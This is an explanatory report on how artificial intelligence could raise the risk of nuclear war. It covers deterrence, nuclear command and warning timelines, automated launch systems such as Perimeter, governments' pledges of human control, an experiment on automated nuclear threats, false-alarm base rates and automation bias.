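# AI and the Risk of Nuclear War: How AI Could Raise It and Which Near-Term Reductions Are Worth Making

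## How nuclear deterrence works and how it can fail

Nuclear war is armed conflict in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. It has happened once, in August 1945, when the United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nine countries have them today. Researchers in security studies and AI governance ask whether artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that used to need human judgement, makes another nuclear war more likely. That depends on how nuclear-armed states deter one another from attacking and how deterrence can fail.

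### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from an act by convincing it that the act would bring it too much harm or be too unlikely to succeed. Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening retaliation. A state that could destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike would have no retaliation to fear, so an arsenal's size matters less than its chance of surviving an attack. Deterrence therefore depends on second-strike capability, which is a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear attack of its own.

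Suppose a government would gain G from striking first, would lose C if the victim hit back, and estimates the chance of retaliation at p. Striking first makes no sense as long as p × C is greater than G. Since C may be tens of millions of deaths, even a small p is enough to deter an attack. But p is only the attacker's estimate, which can be wrong.

A state can retaliate after a nuclear attack only if some of its weapons survive, the launch order reaches them and the warheads get past any defences. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, described a way to undermine each of these conditions in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. A state could destroy its rival's whole arsenal in a counterforce strike (an attack on nuclear forces rather than cities), disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences strong enough to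 stop whatever the rival had left.

Governments guard against this by basing weapons in different ways. The United States keeps about 400 long-range missiles in hardened silos, which are difficult to destroy but whose locations are known. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that can move and hide under netting or in tunnels. Bombers are slow and vulnerable on the ground, but a government can get them airborne in a crisis and still call them back. Submarines are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar and modern boats make very little noise. Britain relies on submarines alone and keeps at least one of its four at sea at all times. In the 80,000 Hours interview he gave with Lalwani, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. That is a maximum, roughly double an American submarine's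 normal load, but he is still right that an attacker who misses a single submarine has probably gained nothing worthwhile.

### From detection to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, sensors and networks that detect attacks and carry launch orders. Governments keep most of the details secret. The American system is the best documented, largely because former officers have written about it, including Bruce Blair, who served in a missile launch centre in the 1970s. The times they give are approximate.

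A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust within a minute or so. Warning crews then have around three minutes to judge whether the signal is real. If they think it may be, senior officers open an emergency conference and bring in the president, and the commander of the nuclear forces explains the options in a briefing that could last as little as 30 seconds. Ground radars cannot detect the missile until it rises above their horizon, so their data arrives perhaps ten to fifteen minutes after launch. The radar data matters because a radar and a heat sensor are unlikely to produce the same error at the same time.

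The president is left with about six minutes to decide, and twelve at most. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six. To launch, the president reads out a code to prove his or her identity, and a command centre then sends the crews a short encrypted order. The crews check it against codes in their safes and turn their keys. Silo-based missiles can leave about five minutes after the president's decision and submarine missiles after about fifteen, and nobody can recall them once they are launched. If the enemy attack comes from a submarine close to the coast, the first warheads may land within ten or fifteen minutes of launch, which eliminates most of the president's time to decide.

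Launch on warning means launching in response to a detected attack before the first enemy warhead has landed. Leaders who expect an attack to destroy their silos have a reason to launch the missiles inside them early. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explain how missiles with several separately aimed warheads strengthen this incentive. One such missile can threaten up to ten silos, so the side that shoots first might destroy ten missiles with one. Russia and the United States have for decades cited the risk of losing their silos as their reason for keeping missiles on high alert.

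With launch on warning, a government may start a nuclear war over a sensor error. Waiting for the first explosions removes that danger, but the defender would lose some or all of its silo missiles, though not its submarines at sea. The case for launch on warning therefore depends on whether the surviving submarines would be enough to deter an attack by themselves. American governments have said that they do not rely on launching under attack, but they have kept the ability to do it. Under Russia's published doctrine, reliable data on a missile launch against its territory is one condition for nuclear use.

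### Four routes to nuclear war

The simplest route to nuclear war is deliberate first use, in which a government decides that nuclear weapons will win a war or stop it from losing one. In August 1958 China began shelling Quemoy, an island that Taiwan held a few miles off the Chinese coast. American commanders had planned to defend it with nuclear strikes on Chinese airfields, and General Nathan Twining, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued for doing so even though he accepted that the Soviet Union might retaliate. President Eisenhower insisted that any first American response be conventional. The crisis faded that autumn. The danger came from a plan that senior officers were ready to carry out, not from a misread radar screen or a loss of control over a weapon.

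A government may also strike first because it believes the enemy is about to attack, which is called preemption. The standard example of this danger is Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. A 1990 American intelligence review judged the danger serious, but the historian Simon Miles later argued from Eastern-bloc archives that Soviet leaders never came close to ordering a strike. Even if he is right, the alert shows how the path to preemption can begin, with one side's precautions giving the other side reason to take its own.

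Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's deliberate action escalates a conflict in a way it did not intend or foresee. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small signalling charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The captain, exhausted and out of contact with Moscow, reportedly wanted to make the torpedo ready, and Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. The crew's recollections date from decades later and disagree about how close the captain came to firing.

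More recent wars have produced the same kind of exposure. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit strategic bombers at airfields across Russia. Wilfred Wan, in *Multi-Domain Escalation Risk*, counts more than 40 damaged aircraft. Kristensen and Korda say only that the attacks damaged several, and estimate that the fleet shrank from around 67 bombers to about 60. Ukraine was attacking planes that fire conventional missiles at its cities, but those planes also belong to Russia's nuclear force. Wan argues that the outcome could have been far worse if Moscow had seen the attacks as a Western attempt to weaken that force.

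The remaining way deterrence can fail is through an accident or false alarm, when no one has chosen war. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and the screen warned that the United States had launched a missile. The computer assigned the warning its highest reliability rating. Within minutes, the system reported four more launches.

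The alarm came at a tense time. Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to place new American missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet intelligence officers had orders to look for signs of a surprise attack. Petrov, whose job was to tell his superiors what the alarm meant, reported that it was false.

He doubted the alarm mostly for reasons outside the data on the screen. He thought an American first strike would use hundreds of missiles, since five would invite retaliation without preventing it. He also knew that the satellite system had been rushed into service, and he did not fully trust it. The operators who watched the satellites' optical images could see no missiles, and ground radars later detected none either. He told interviewers afterwards that he had not been certain. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight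 reflecting off high clouds at an angle that caused the satellites' sensors to register it as rocket exhaust.

Petrov's superiors first praised him, then reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s, after a retired Soviet general described it. The evidence doesn't show that Petrov single-handedly prevented a nuclear war, as retellings often claim. He had no authority to launch anything, other officers and other sensors would have been involved before any launch order, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done with a confirmed warning. The episode does show that the system gave a false warning of an attack with the highest confidence rating, and that Petrov overruled it by relying on his judgement of how a sane enemy would behave, which no part of the system had been built to assess.

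### Arsenals and treaties in late 2026

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the nine nuclear-armed states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old warheads. About 4,012 warheads were on missiles or at bomber bases. Of these, 2,100 to 2,200 were on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American.

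| State | Usable warheads, January 2026 (estimates) | Main means of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| United States | 3,700 | Silos, submarines, bombers |
| China | 620 | Silos, mobile launchers, submarines, bombers |
| France | 290 | Submarines, fighter aircraft |
| United Kingdom | 225 | Submarines |
| India | 190 | Land-based missiles, aircraft, submarines |
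| Pakistan | 170 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| Israel | 90 | Land-based missiles, aircraft |
| North Korea | 60 | Land-based missiles |

*Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, published in The News, gives a range for the two largest stockpiles, and the American figure is the lower end of that range. The British figure is the world total minus the other eight stockpiles. Every number in the table is an outside estimate, and most of the governments publish less than they used to.

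China's nuclear forces are changing fastest. Its stockpile grew by only about 20 warheads in 2025, but it now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. The US Department of Defense believes China has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields. China traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a hasty launch almost impossible. Kristensen and Korda think it may now keep up to 34 warheads with operational forces. They also report that China is developing an early-warning system and moving towards a posture like that of Russia and the United States. China is probably making these changes to protect its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but they would also leave its leaders, like those of the other two powers, with minutes to decide whether an alarm is genuine.

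New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, a VietNamNet article based on Russian state media. It also provided for inspections, but these stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Before it expired, Moscow offered to keep the warhead limits for another year if Washington did the same, and says it received no answer. The American government wants China in any new agreement, and Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account.

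No binding limit has replaced New START. Two days after it expired, the arms control podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. By October, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Садитесь, тройка!* that the United States and Russia had no arms control treaty, unspoken understanding or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misread signals remain in force, including one from September 1971, but they do not limit the number of weapons.

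On 19 November 2026, Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. In a joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their governments, with Britain and France, had affirmed the same principle in January 2022, in a joint text published by the White House as *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Russia invaded Ukraine the next month amid open nuclear threats. The promise of three-way talks is more substantial, since Washington had made China's participation its condition. But as Gulf News's *'No winners in nuclear war'* pointed out, the leaders set no deadline, chose no format and did not commit themselves to a treaty.

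### Where AI enters

Armed forces could raise the risk of nuclear war by using AI to watch for attacks, sort intelligence, recommend actions or, in the extreme case, launch weapons. Perimeter, the Soviet system for passing on a launch order after the leadership's death, is an early system similar to that extreme case. These uses of AI most directly affect the risks of false alarms and inadvertent escalation. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI already contributes to many NC3 systems. They report a general assumption that it is mainly used there for support work such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring, while launch authority, targeting and crisis advice are left to people. Secrecy makes that assumption hard to check.

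AI could also raise the risk by creating tension between states, even if no army connects it to a nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that nuclear deterrence stops a technologically superior state from imposing its will on a weaker nuclear rival. If a government comes to believe that its rival's AI will soon locate its submarines or give the rival a permanent lead, it may build more warheads and put more of them on alert, or consider attacking while it still can. A false belief could have the same effects. Of the routes to nuclear war, this fear most affects deliberate first use and preemption.

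Diplomats have focused mostly on AI inside NC3. Wan finds this too narrow and worries more about the growing overlap between conventional and nuclear forces. The dangers also reinforce each other, because a government that fears a disarming strike will want to decide faster, which gives it more reason to let software make part of the decision.

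## Human control of launch decisions and automated threats

A government must decide who makes the final choice to fire, however much software it uses in its launch process. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will, but some of their statements allow far more automation than others.

### Degrees of human control

A nuclear force has a human in the loop if it cannot launch a weapon unless a person decides to. The US Department of Defense has used a similar idea for conventional weapons since 2012. Under its definition, set out in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), an operator has to select the specific targets and authorise the attack on them. With a human on the loop, the system can select and attack targets by itself, and the person only supervises and can step in to stop it. The difference matters most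 when the crew does not act because it is dead, confused or cut off, since only a system with a human on the loop would then go ahead with an attack.

Meaningful human control is a stricter standard with no agreed definition. Campaigners against autonomous weapons brought the phrase into diplomacy around 2013 because a person can press a button without understanding what it does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons its designers and users would consider relevant, and at least one person must understand it well enough to bear responsibility for what it does. The Stockholm institute SIPRI (2026) notes that scholars still debate the term, and that the American government affirms human "control" over nuclear decisions but speaks of human "judgement" over conventional force.

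### Perimeter, delegated authority and the two-minute decision

The Soviet Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, is difficult to place in these categories. In *Delegating Destruction*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe how it worked. Once someone activated the system, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was no link, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker. That official could then fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz think Perimeter may still be active in some form.

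Perimeter had a human in the loop, since nothing would launch unless the official in the bunker acted. But he would have been relying on automated findings that an attack had happened, that the leaders were dead and that he was now in charge, with little means of checking them. An accidental explosion combined with a broken communications link could in principle have produced the same findings. Whether his control was meaningful depends on what else he could find out from inside the bunker, which is unclear from public accounts.

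There is also a case that Perimeter made the world safer. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on it, later argued that leaders who trusted it to retaliate after their deaths had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning, because they could switch the system on and wait.

Delegating authority to officers in advance is a different problem, because it need not involve a machine. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) note in *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Each British missile submarine carries a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The commander has to work out whether that has happened, reportedly by checks that include whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. Both arrangements leave the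 decision to someone unelected, yet they still count as keeping a human in the loop, because the phrase does not specify which person should decide.

Suppose an officer has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation to launch, which is close to the few minutes that American warning crews and presidents already have. The officer is formally in the loop, but to have real control he would need evidence that had not passed through the same software, time to examine it and the freedom to refuse.

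If the software wrongly recommends a launch f times in a century and the officer rejects a share d of those recommendations, mistaken launches happen f × (1 − d) times a century. When d is close to zero, the officer's presence makes almost no difference, although the government can truthfully claim to have kept a human in the loop. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warned in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that the speed AI makes possible may endanger human oversight of key decisions and of the plans behind them. The next section covers experiments on how often people overrule machine advice.

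### What governments have promised

The official texts differ in which steps they reserve for people: informing a launch decision, making it or carrying it out. None lists what it permits, so the last column of the table is inferred from their wording alone.

| Text | What has to stay human | What the wording still permits |
|---|---|---|
| British defence AI strategy, June 2022 | "Political control" of the weapons at all times | Any use of AI that leaves politicians in charge |
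| Joint paper by the United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision | AI that processes warning data, if people also take part |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | AI in detecting attacks, giving advice and transmitting orders |
| Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Actions that carry out the president's decision | AI that informs or recommends the decision |
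| Chinese white paper, November 2025 | "Ultimate responsibility", and control of the weapon systems | Automated steps for which a person answers |
| Russian report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A "decisive role" for human judgement | A semi-automatic system like Perimeter |
| American report to the same conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions, "in all cases" | Much the same as the joint paper of 2022 |

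The Biden–Xi statement is politically the most notable because rivals made it together, but its wording is among the loosest. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a leader who switched on a fully automatic system might claim that switching it on was the human decision. The 2022 joint paper leaves less room for that argument because it also covers carrying out the decision, which a fully automatic system would do with no person involved.

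In Section 1638, Congress stated as policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of positive human action in carrying out the president's decisions. The section is narrower than people often suggest, because it does not cover the evidence and advice that reach the president. In its May 2026 report, the Trump administration went further and promised a human in the loop for informing those decisions as well.

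Russia has been the most guarded of the large powers. In December 2024 it called human control over AI-equipped weapons an important constraint, but opposed terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define them. Schwartz and Horowitz's January 2026 study classified Russia as having made no public commitment like those of the other large powers. Russia's report to the treaty conference came closer, but it described current practice without promising to continue it.

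Pakistan supports meaningful human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. India told a UN committee on 19 October 2026 that humans should make these decisions, according to *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026). The Arms Control Association's collection of state statements includes none from Israel or North Korea.

Most governments want more than this. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands human control and oversight over all of NC3 and urges nuclear-armed states to publish doctrines under which no AI system could initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina,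 Burundi and the Central African Republic. No nuclear weapons state supported it (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*), so China must have abstained.

The resolution takes note of the British and French wording of 2022, yet both countries opposed it, possibly because it asks for more than they had promised. It covers the entire command system and invites governments to tell international forums how they are carrying out their policies. Like almost all General Assembly resolutions on security, it is not binding.

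American policy on military AI in general has also hardened. In 2024, a UN committee passed a broader resolution on the subject by 165 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States voted against a similar resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. That resolution still passed, by 166 to 5 in committee and 167 to 5 in the full General Assembly, with five abstentions each time.

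The UN General Assembly again included the use of AI in nuclear command on its agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. That December, 75 states at the first review conference of the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed governments to keep their weapons under full human control. None of the nine nuclear-armed governments attended, ETV Bharat reported.

Nobody can easily check whether a government keeps a promise to leave launch decisions to humans. Inspectors can count missile silos, but an automatic launch program might differ from a supervised one by only a few lines of code, which a government could change after inspectors leave. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), acknowledges that agreements on AI are hard to verify and recommends that states manage the risks by imposing limits on themselves.

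### Whether a leader would delegate a launch

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues mainly on political grounds that no government is likely to hand the launch decision to a machine. Leaders rarely lack confidence in their own judgement, and they would not give up the most important decision of their lives. According to the essay, Biden and Xi found it easy to renounce AI control of launches because neither would ever have considered it. Voters in a democracy would punish a leader who proposed it, and autocrats are even less willing to share power. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

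The essay adds technical and military reasons. An enemy could try to fool the AI by manipulating its input data, and there is no data from a real nuclear war to train it on. Armed forces want AI for fast conventional fighting, where they have to find thousands of moving targets, but nuclear planners mostly choose large, fixed targets well ahead of time. The essay also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, since a government would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

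The political argument is persuasive for a leader who expects to be alive and in contact with the armed forces when the decision comes, but the Soviet Perimeter system was built for a case in which the leaders were dead. A ruler who would never let a computer overrule him may still want one to retaliate after his death, and self-regard could explain both attitudes. The Soviet case also gives the essay some support. The journalist David Hoffman reported that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version and rejected it, even though they feared an American first strike and answered to no voters.

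The case for automating launch decisions is strongest for a weaker state that fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that some leaders without a secure second-strike capability might think an automated system would help deter such an attack. If the launch order no longer has to come from a living leader, an attacker gains less by killing the leader. Delegating launch authority to officers would have a similar effect, but an officer might refuse to fire, fire without good reason or join a coup.

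If either a disarming attack or a mistaken launch would destroy a state, an automated launch system makes that state safer only if it reduces the yearly chance that an enemy attempts such an attack by more than the yearly chance that the system launches by mistake. For a country with submarines at sea, the reduction is close to zero because the submarines already deter the attack. It may look large to a ruler who has a few dozen land-based missiles and thinks an attack is likely.

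North Korea fits this description better than any other state. A law it passed in September 2022 orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system. The law does not specify whether officers or a machine would carry out the order. It seems more likely to mean standing instructions to officers, but a state would automate launches for the same reason, to ensure it can retaliate even if its command system is destroyed.

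Some Americans want an automated system too. In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave a president too little time to respond. Their argument is weaker for the United States than for North Korea, because American submarines would survive the loss of Washington, and their retaliation would be devastating even if the launch order arrived an hour late.

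The main objection to all such systems is that nobody can estimate e. Schwartz and Horowitz point to automation that failed elsewhere. Flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX caused two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, and automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off the American stock market in 2010. Engineers can read the fixed rules that a system like Perimeter follows, but a program that has learned from data is harder to inspect. Hackers might make either kind fire or prevent it from firing. A government that understood these risks would probably not automate launches to protect itself, but it might do so to frighten another country.

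### How automation could make a threat more believable

Nuclear threats are hard to make credible. A nuclear-armed state might invade a neighbour and threaten to use nuclear weapons against anyone who intervenes. A rival that could retaliate in kind may well ignore the threat, because carrying it out would be suicidal for the invader. Largely for this reason, the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann concluded in 2017 that nuclear weapons are of little use beyond self-defence. Others, including Matthew Kroenig, think that a state willing to run greater risks can still use them to coerce its rivals.

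The economist Thomas Schelling showed how a threat might work even when nobody would deliberately carry it out. He imagined two mountain climbers tied together. One of them can't credibly threaten to jump, but he can move towards the edge, where he might slip and take both of them down. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The target of a threat should back down if q × L is greater than V, where q is its estimate of the chance of a nuclear strike if it resists, L is the loss it would suffer from the strike and V is the value of what it is defending. Nuclear weapons make L enormous, so the difficulty in making such a threat work is raising q.

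Leaders can make a nuclear threat more likely to be carried out by putting missiles on high alert, making public threats that would be embarrassing to abandon, or giving launch authority to officers. A person still has to choose to fire, and may refuse. An automated system removes that choice, and a computer has no fear of retaliation unless its programmers build in some equivalent. Theorists compare this to a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving the other driver to swerve or crash. But the threatening state also loses control over the outcome, and a false sensor reading could start the war the threat was meant to prevent.

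### The experiment on British citizens and MPs

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this reasoning on people who might face such a threat. Participants read about a crisis in 2030. The war in Ukraine is over, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and his army has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign of NATO using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps control of the launch decision, while in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the second the automated system is on.

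They ran the experiment three times, twice with samples of the public and once with MPs. Each member of the public read one version, but the MPs read both, in random order, because there were too few of them to split into groups. The second and third runs dropped a sentence stressing that a computer would make the final decision "rather than Putin", since an actual system might have an override.

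| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | 12.3 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) |
| Willingness to back down | Strong opposition to attacking rose from 10.9% to 20% | No significant difference, though in the expected direction | Support for attacking about 9 percentage points lower |
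| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 percentage points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference |

The MPs' answers only partly fit the theory that automated threats make people back down by convincing them that the weapons will be launched. The MPs became more willing to back down, but they didn't think a strike was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations, which the study did not test. MPs may have been less sure of their estimate of the risk when a machine was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the lack of an effect on credibility suggests that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited.

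In the first public sample, between 42 and 47% of people still supported military action after reading the threat, depending on the version they read. An automated threat did not significantly raise support for military spending or opposition to nuclear disarmament compared with an ordinary nuclear threat. It did significantly raise both compared with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons, as Schwartz and Horowitz reported in the earlier version of their paper. An automated threat might therefore win a crisis for the state that makes it but leave that state facing a better-armed opponent.

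All three runs used the same invasion and the same two countries, and the participants answered a survey with nothing at risk. The prime minister and defence chiefs, rather than ordinary MPs, would handle such a crisis. The experiment measured only how the targets of a threat react, so it provides no direct evidence that a Russian leader, or any other, would accept the danger of building the system.

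### The incentive to bluff

A government could try to gain the advantage without the danger by claiming to have an automated system that it had never built or had left switched off. Schwartz and Horowitz note that their argument requires only that the target believe the claim might be true. If the target thought the claim had an even chance of being true, and the effect shrank in proportion, the 12.3-point rise in the perceived chance of nuclear use would fall to about 6 points. That would still be a gain from a claim that is easy to make. The experiment can't show whether this would happen, because its participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on.

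A bluff would be hard to expose for the same reason a promise of human control is hard to verify. But other governments know this and would discount a claim that anyone could make, especially if little was at stake, since few leaders would take such a risk for a small gain. A bluffer might try to persuade them with public announcements, private messages or a demonstration. It could also stay vague so that backing down would be less embarrassing.

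The Soviet Union kept its retaliatory system, Perimeter, secret, and the public learned of it only in 1993, when Bruce Blair described it. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders that someone would retaliate, but it could not deter an enemy that did not know about it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) call Perimeter fundamentally defensive and worry more about a state that publicizes such a system while invading its neighbour.

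Even a bluff about automated launch could be dangerous. An opponent that believed it might put its forces on higher alert or attack the command system before the machine could act. If the opponent doubted the threat, it might cross the red line, and the bluffing government would then have to back down in public or order the launch itself. A convincing demonstration also requires working parts, so a government that set out to bluff could end up building most of a real system.

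## False alarms, machine advice and forged evidence

A president who alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons still learns almost everything about an incoming attack from machines and advisers. AI could shape that information when software turns sensor readings into missile tracks, when crews judge whether the tracks show a real attack, when analysts sort intelligence about the enemy, and when advisers propose a response. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a human decision-maker, or recommends an action.

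### What is in use and what is planned

Most of what outsiders know is about the United States. Austin Long, a former deputy director for strategic stability on the US Joint Staff, describes the existing systems in an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) covers some newer projects.

| Step | Documented use | Planned or only proposed |
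|---|---|---|
| Turning sensor data into missile tracks | Highly automated processing of infrared and radar data | Machine-learning software to reject false tracks, in development in 2024 |
| Judging whether an attack is real | Human crews working from the processed data | Software to combine satellite, radar and intelligence data, announced in September 2026 |
| Summarising intelligence | Machine learning for the first sorting of satellite images | AI summaries for leaders in a crisis |
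| Recommending a response | A paper handbook for the president | An AI adviser that suggests nuclear options |

Northrop Grumman was developing the software to reduce false tracks for the US Space Force. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether the object is a missile. The plan to combine data comes from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces. The unit hopes the combined data will reveal connections that human analysts miss.

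Long imagines replacing the paper handbook, a binder known as the Black Book, in stages: first the same pages on a tablet, then links to databases, then a program that predicts what the president wants to know, and finally one that recommends options with their pros and cons. He thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk, because researchers have only begun to understand how human judgement and advanced AI interact. Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), fears that commanders under pressure will choose from a computer-generated menu that leaves out more creative ways to end a crisis. These concerns are still speculative, and no nuclear-armed government has publicly described such tools.

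Armed forces use AI much more openly in conventional war. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, which helps find targets in images and other data, to do with twenty people what a targeting cell in the Iraq war did with more than 2,000. American commanders also relied on Maven in the 2026 war against Iran. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about AI assessments that rest on poorly checked intelligence. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover tools like Maven. Officers who learn to rely on these tools in conventional war may bring the same habits to a nuclear warning centre.

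### How often an alarm would be real

Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very good warning system would give mostly false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack is 0.1% a year, and that the system detects 99% of attacks and gives one serious false alarm every ten years. Over a thousand years it would produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so an alarm would be real about 1% of the time. If better software cut false alarms to one a century, an alarm would still be real only about 9% of the time.

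Better warning reduces the risk of a mistaken launch only if leaders' readiness to act on an alarm rises by a smaller factor than false alarms fall. As when an officer has to approve a machine's launch recommendations, the risk is the number of false alarms a year multiplied by the chance that leaders launch in response to one (r). With one false alarm every ten years and r at 1%, there would be one mistaken launch every thousand years on average. With false alarms cut to one a century, the risk halves if r rises to 5%, stays the same if r rises to 10% and doubles if r rises to 20%.

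Leaders would have good reason to take alarms more seriously if false ones became rarer. When false alarms become ten times rarer, the odds that a given alarm is real become ten times higher. If a leader also became ten times as likely to launch in response to an alarm, the risk of launching on a false one would not fall at all, even though the leader had made no mistake in reasoning.

An alarm is also more likely to be real in a crisis than yearly averages suggest. Suppose that in the worst week of a confrontation the chance of a real attack is 1%. With one false alarm every ten years, the chance of a false alarm that week is about 0.2%, so an alarm would be real about 84% of the time. A leader might well act on it, and acting on it would start a nuclear war by mistake about one time in six. If false alarms were cut to one a century, an alarm that week would be real 98% of the time. This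 assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis than in calm weeks, which is optimistic because forces on both sides would be moving in unusual ways and somebody might be interfering with the sensors.

### Whether people defer to machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence weighs against it. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because the machine raised no alert. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

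Both mistakes have contributed to deaths. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) blame two accidents involving the Patriot air-defence system, which killed three people in 2003, on errors in the automated identification of aircraft and an established habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

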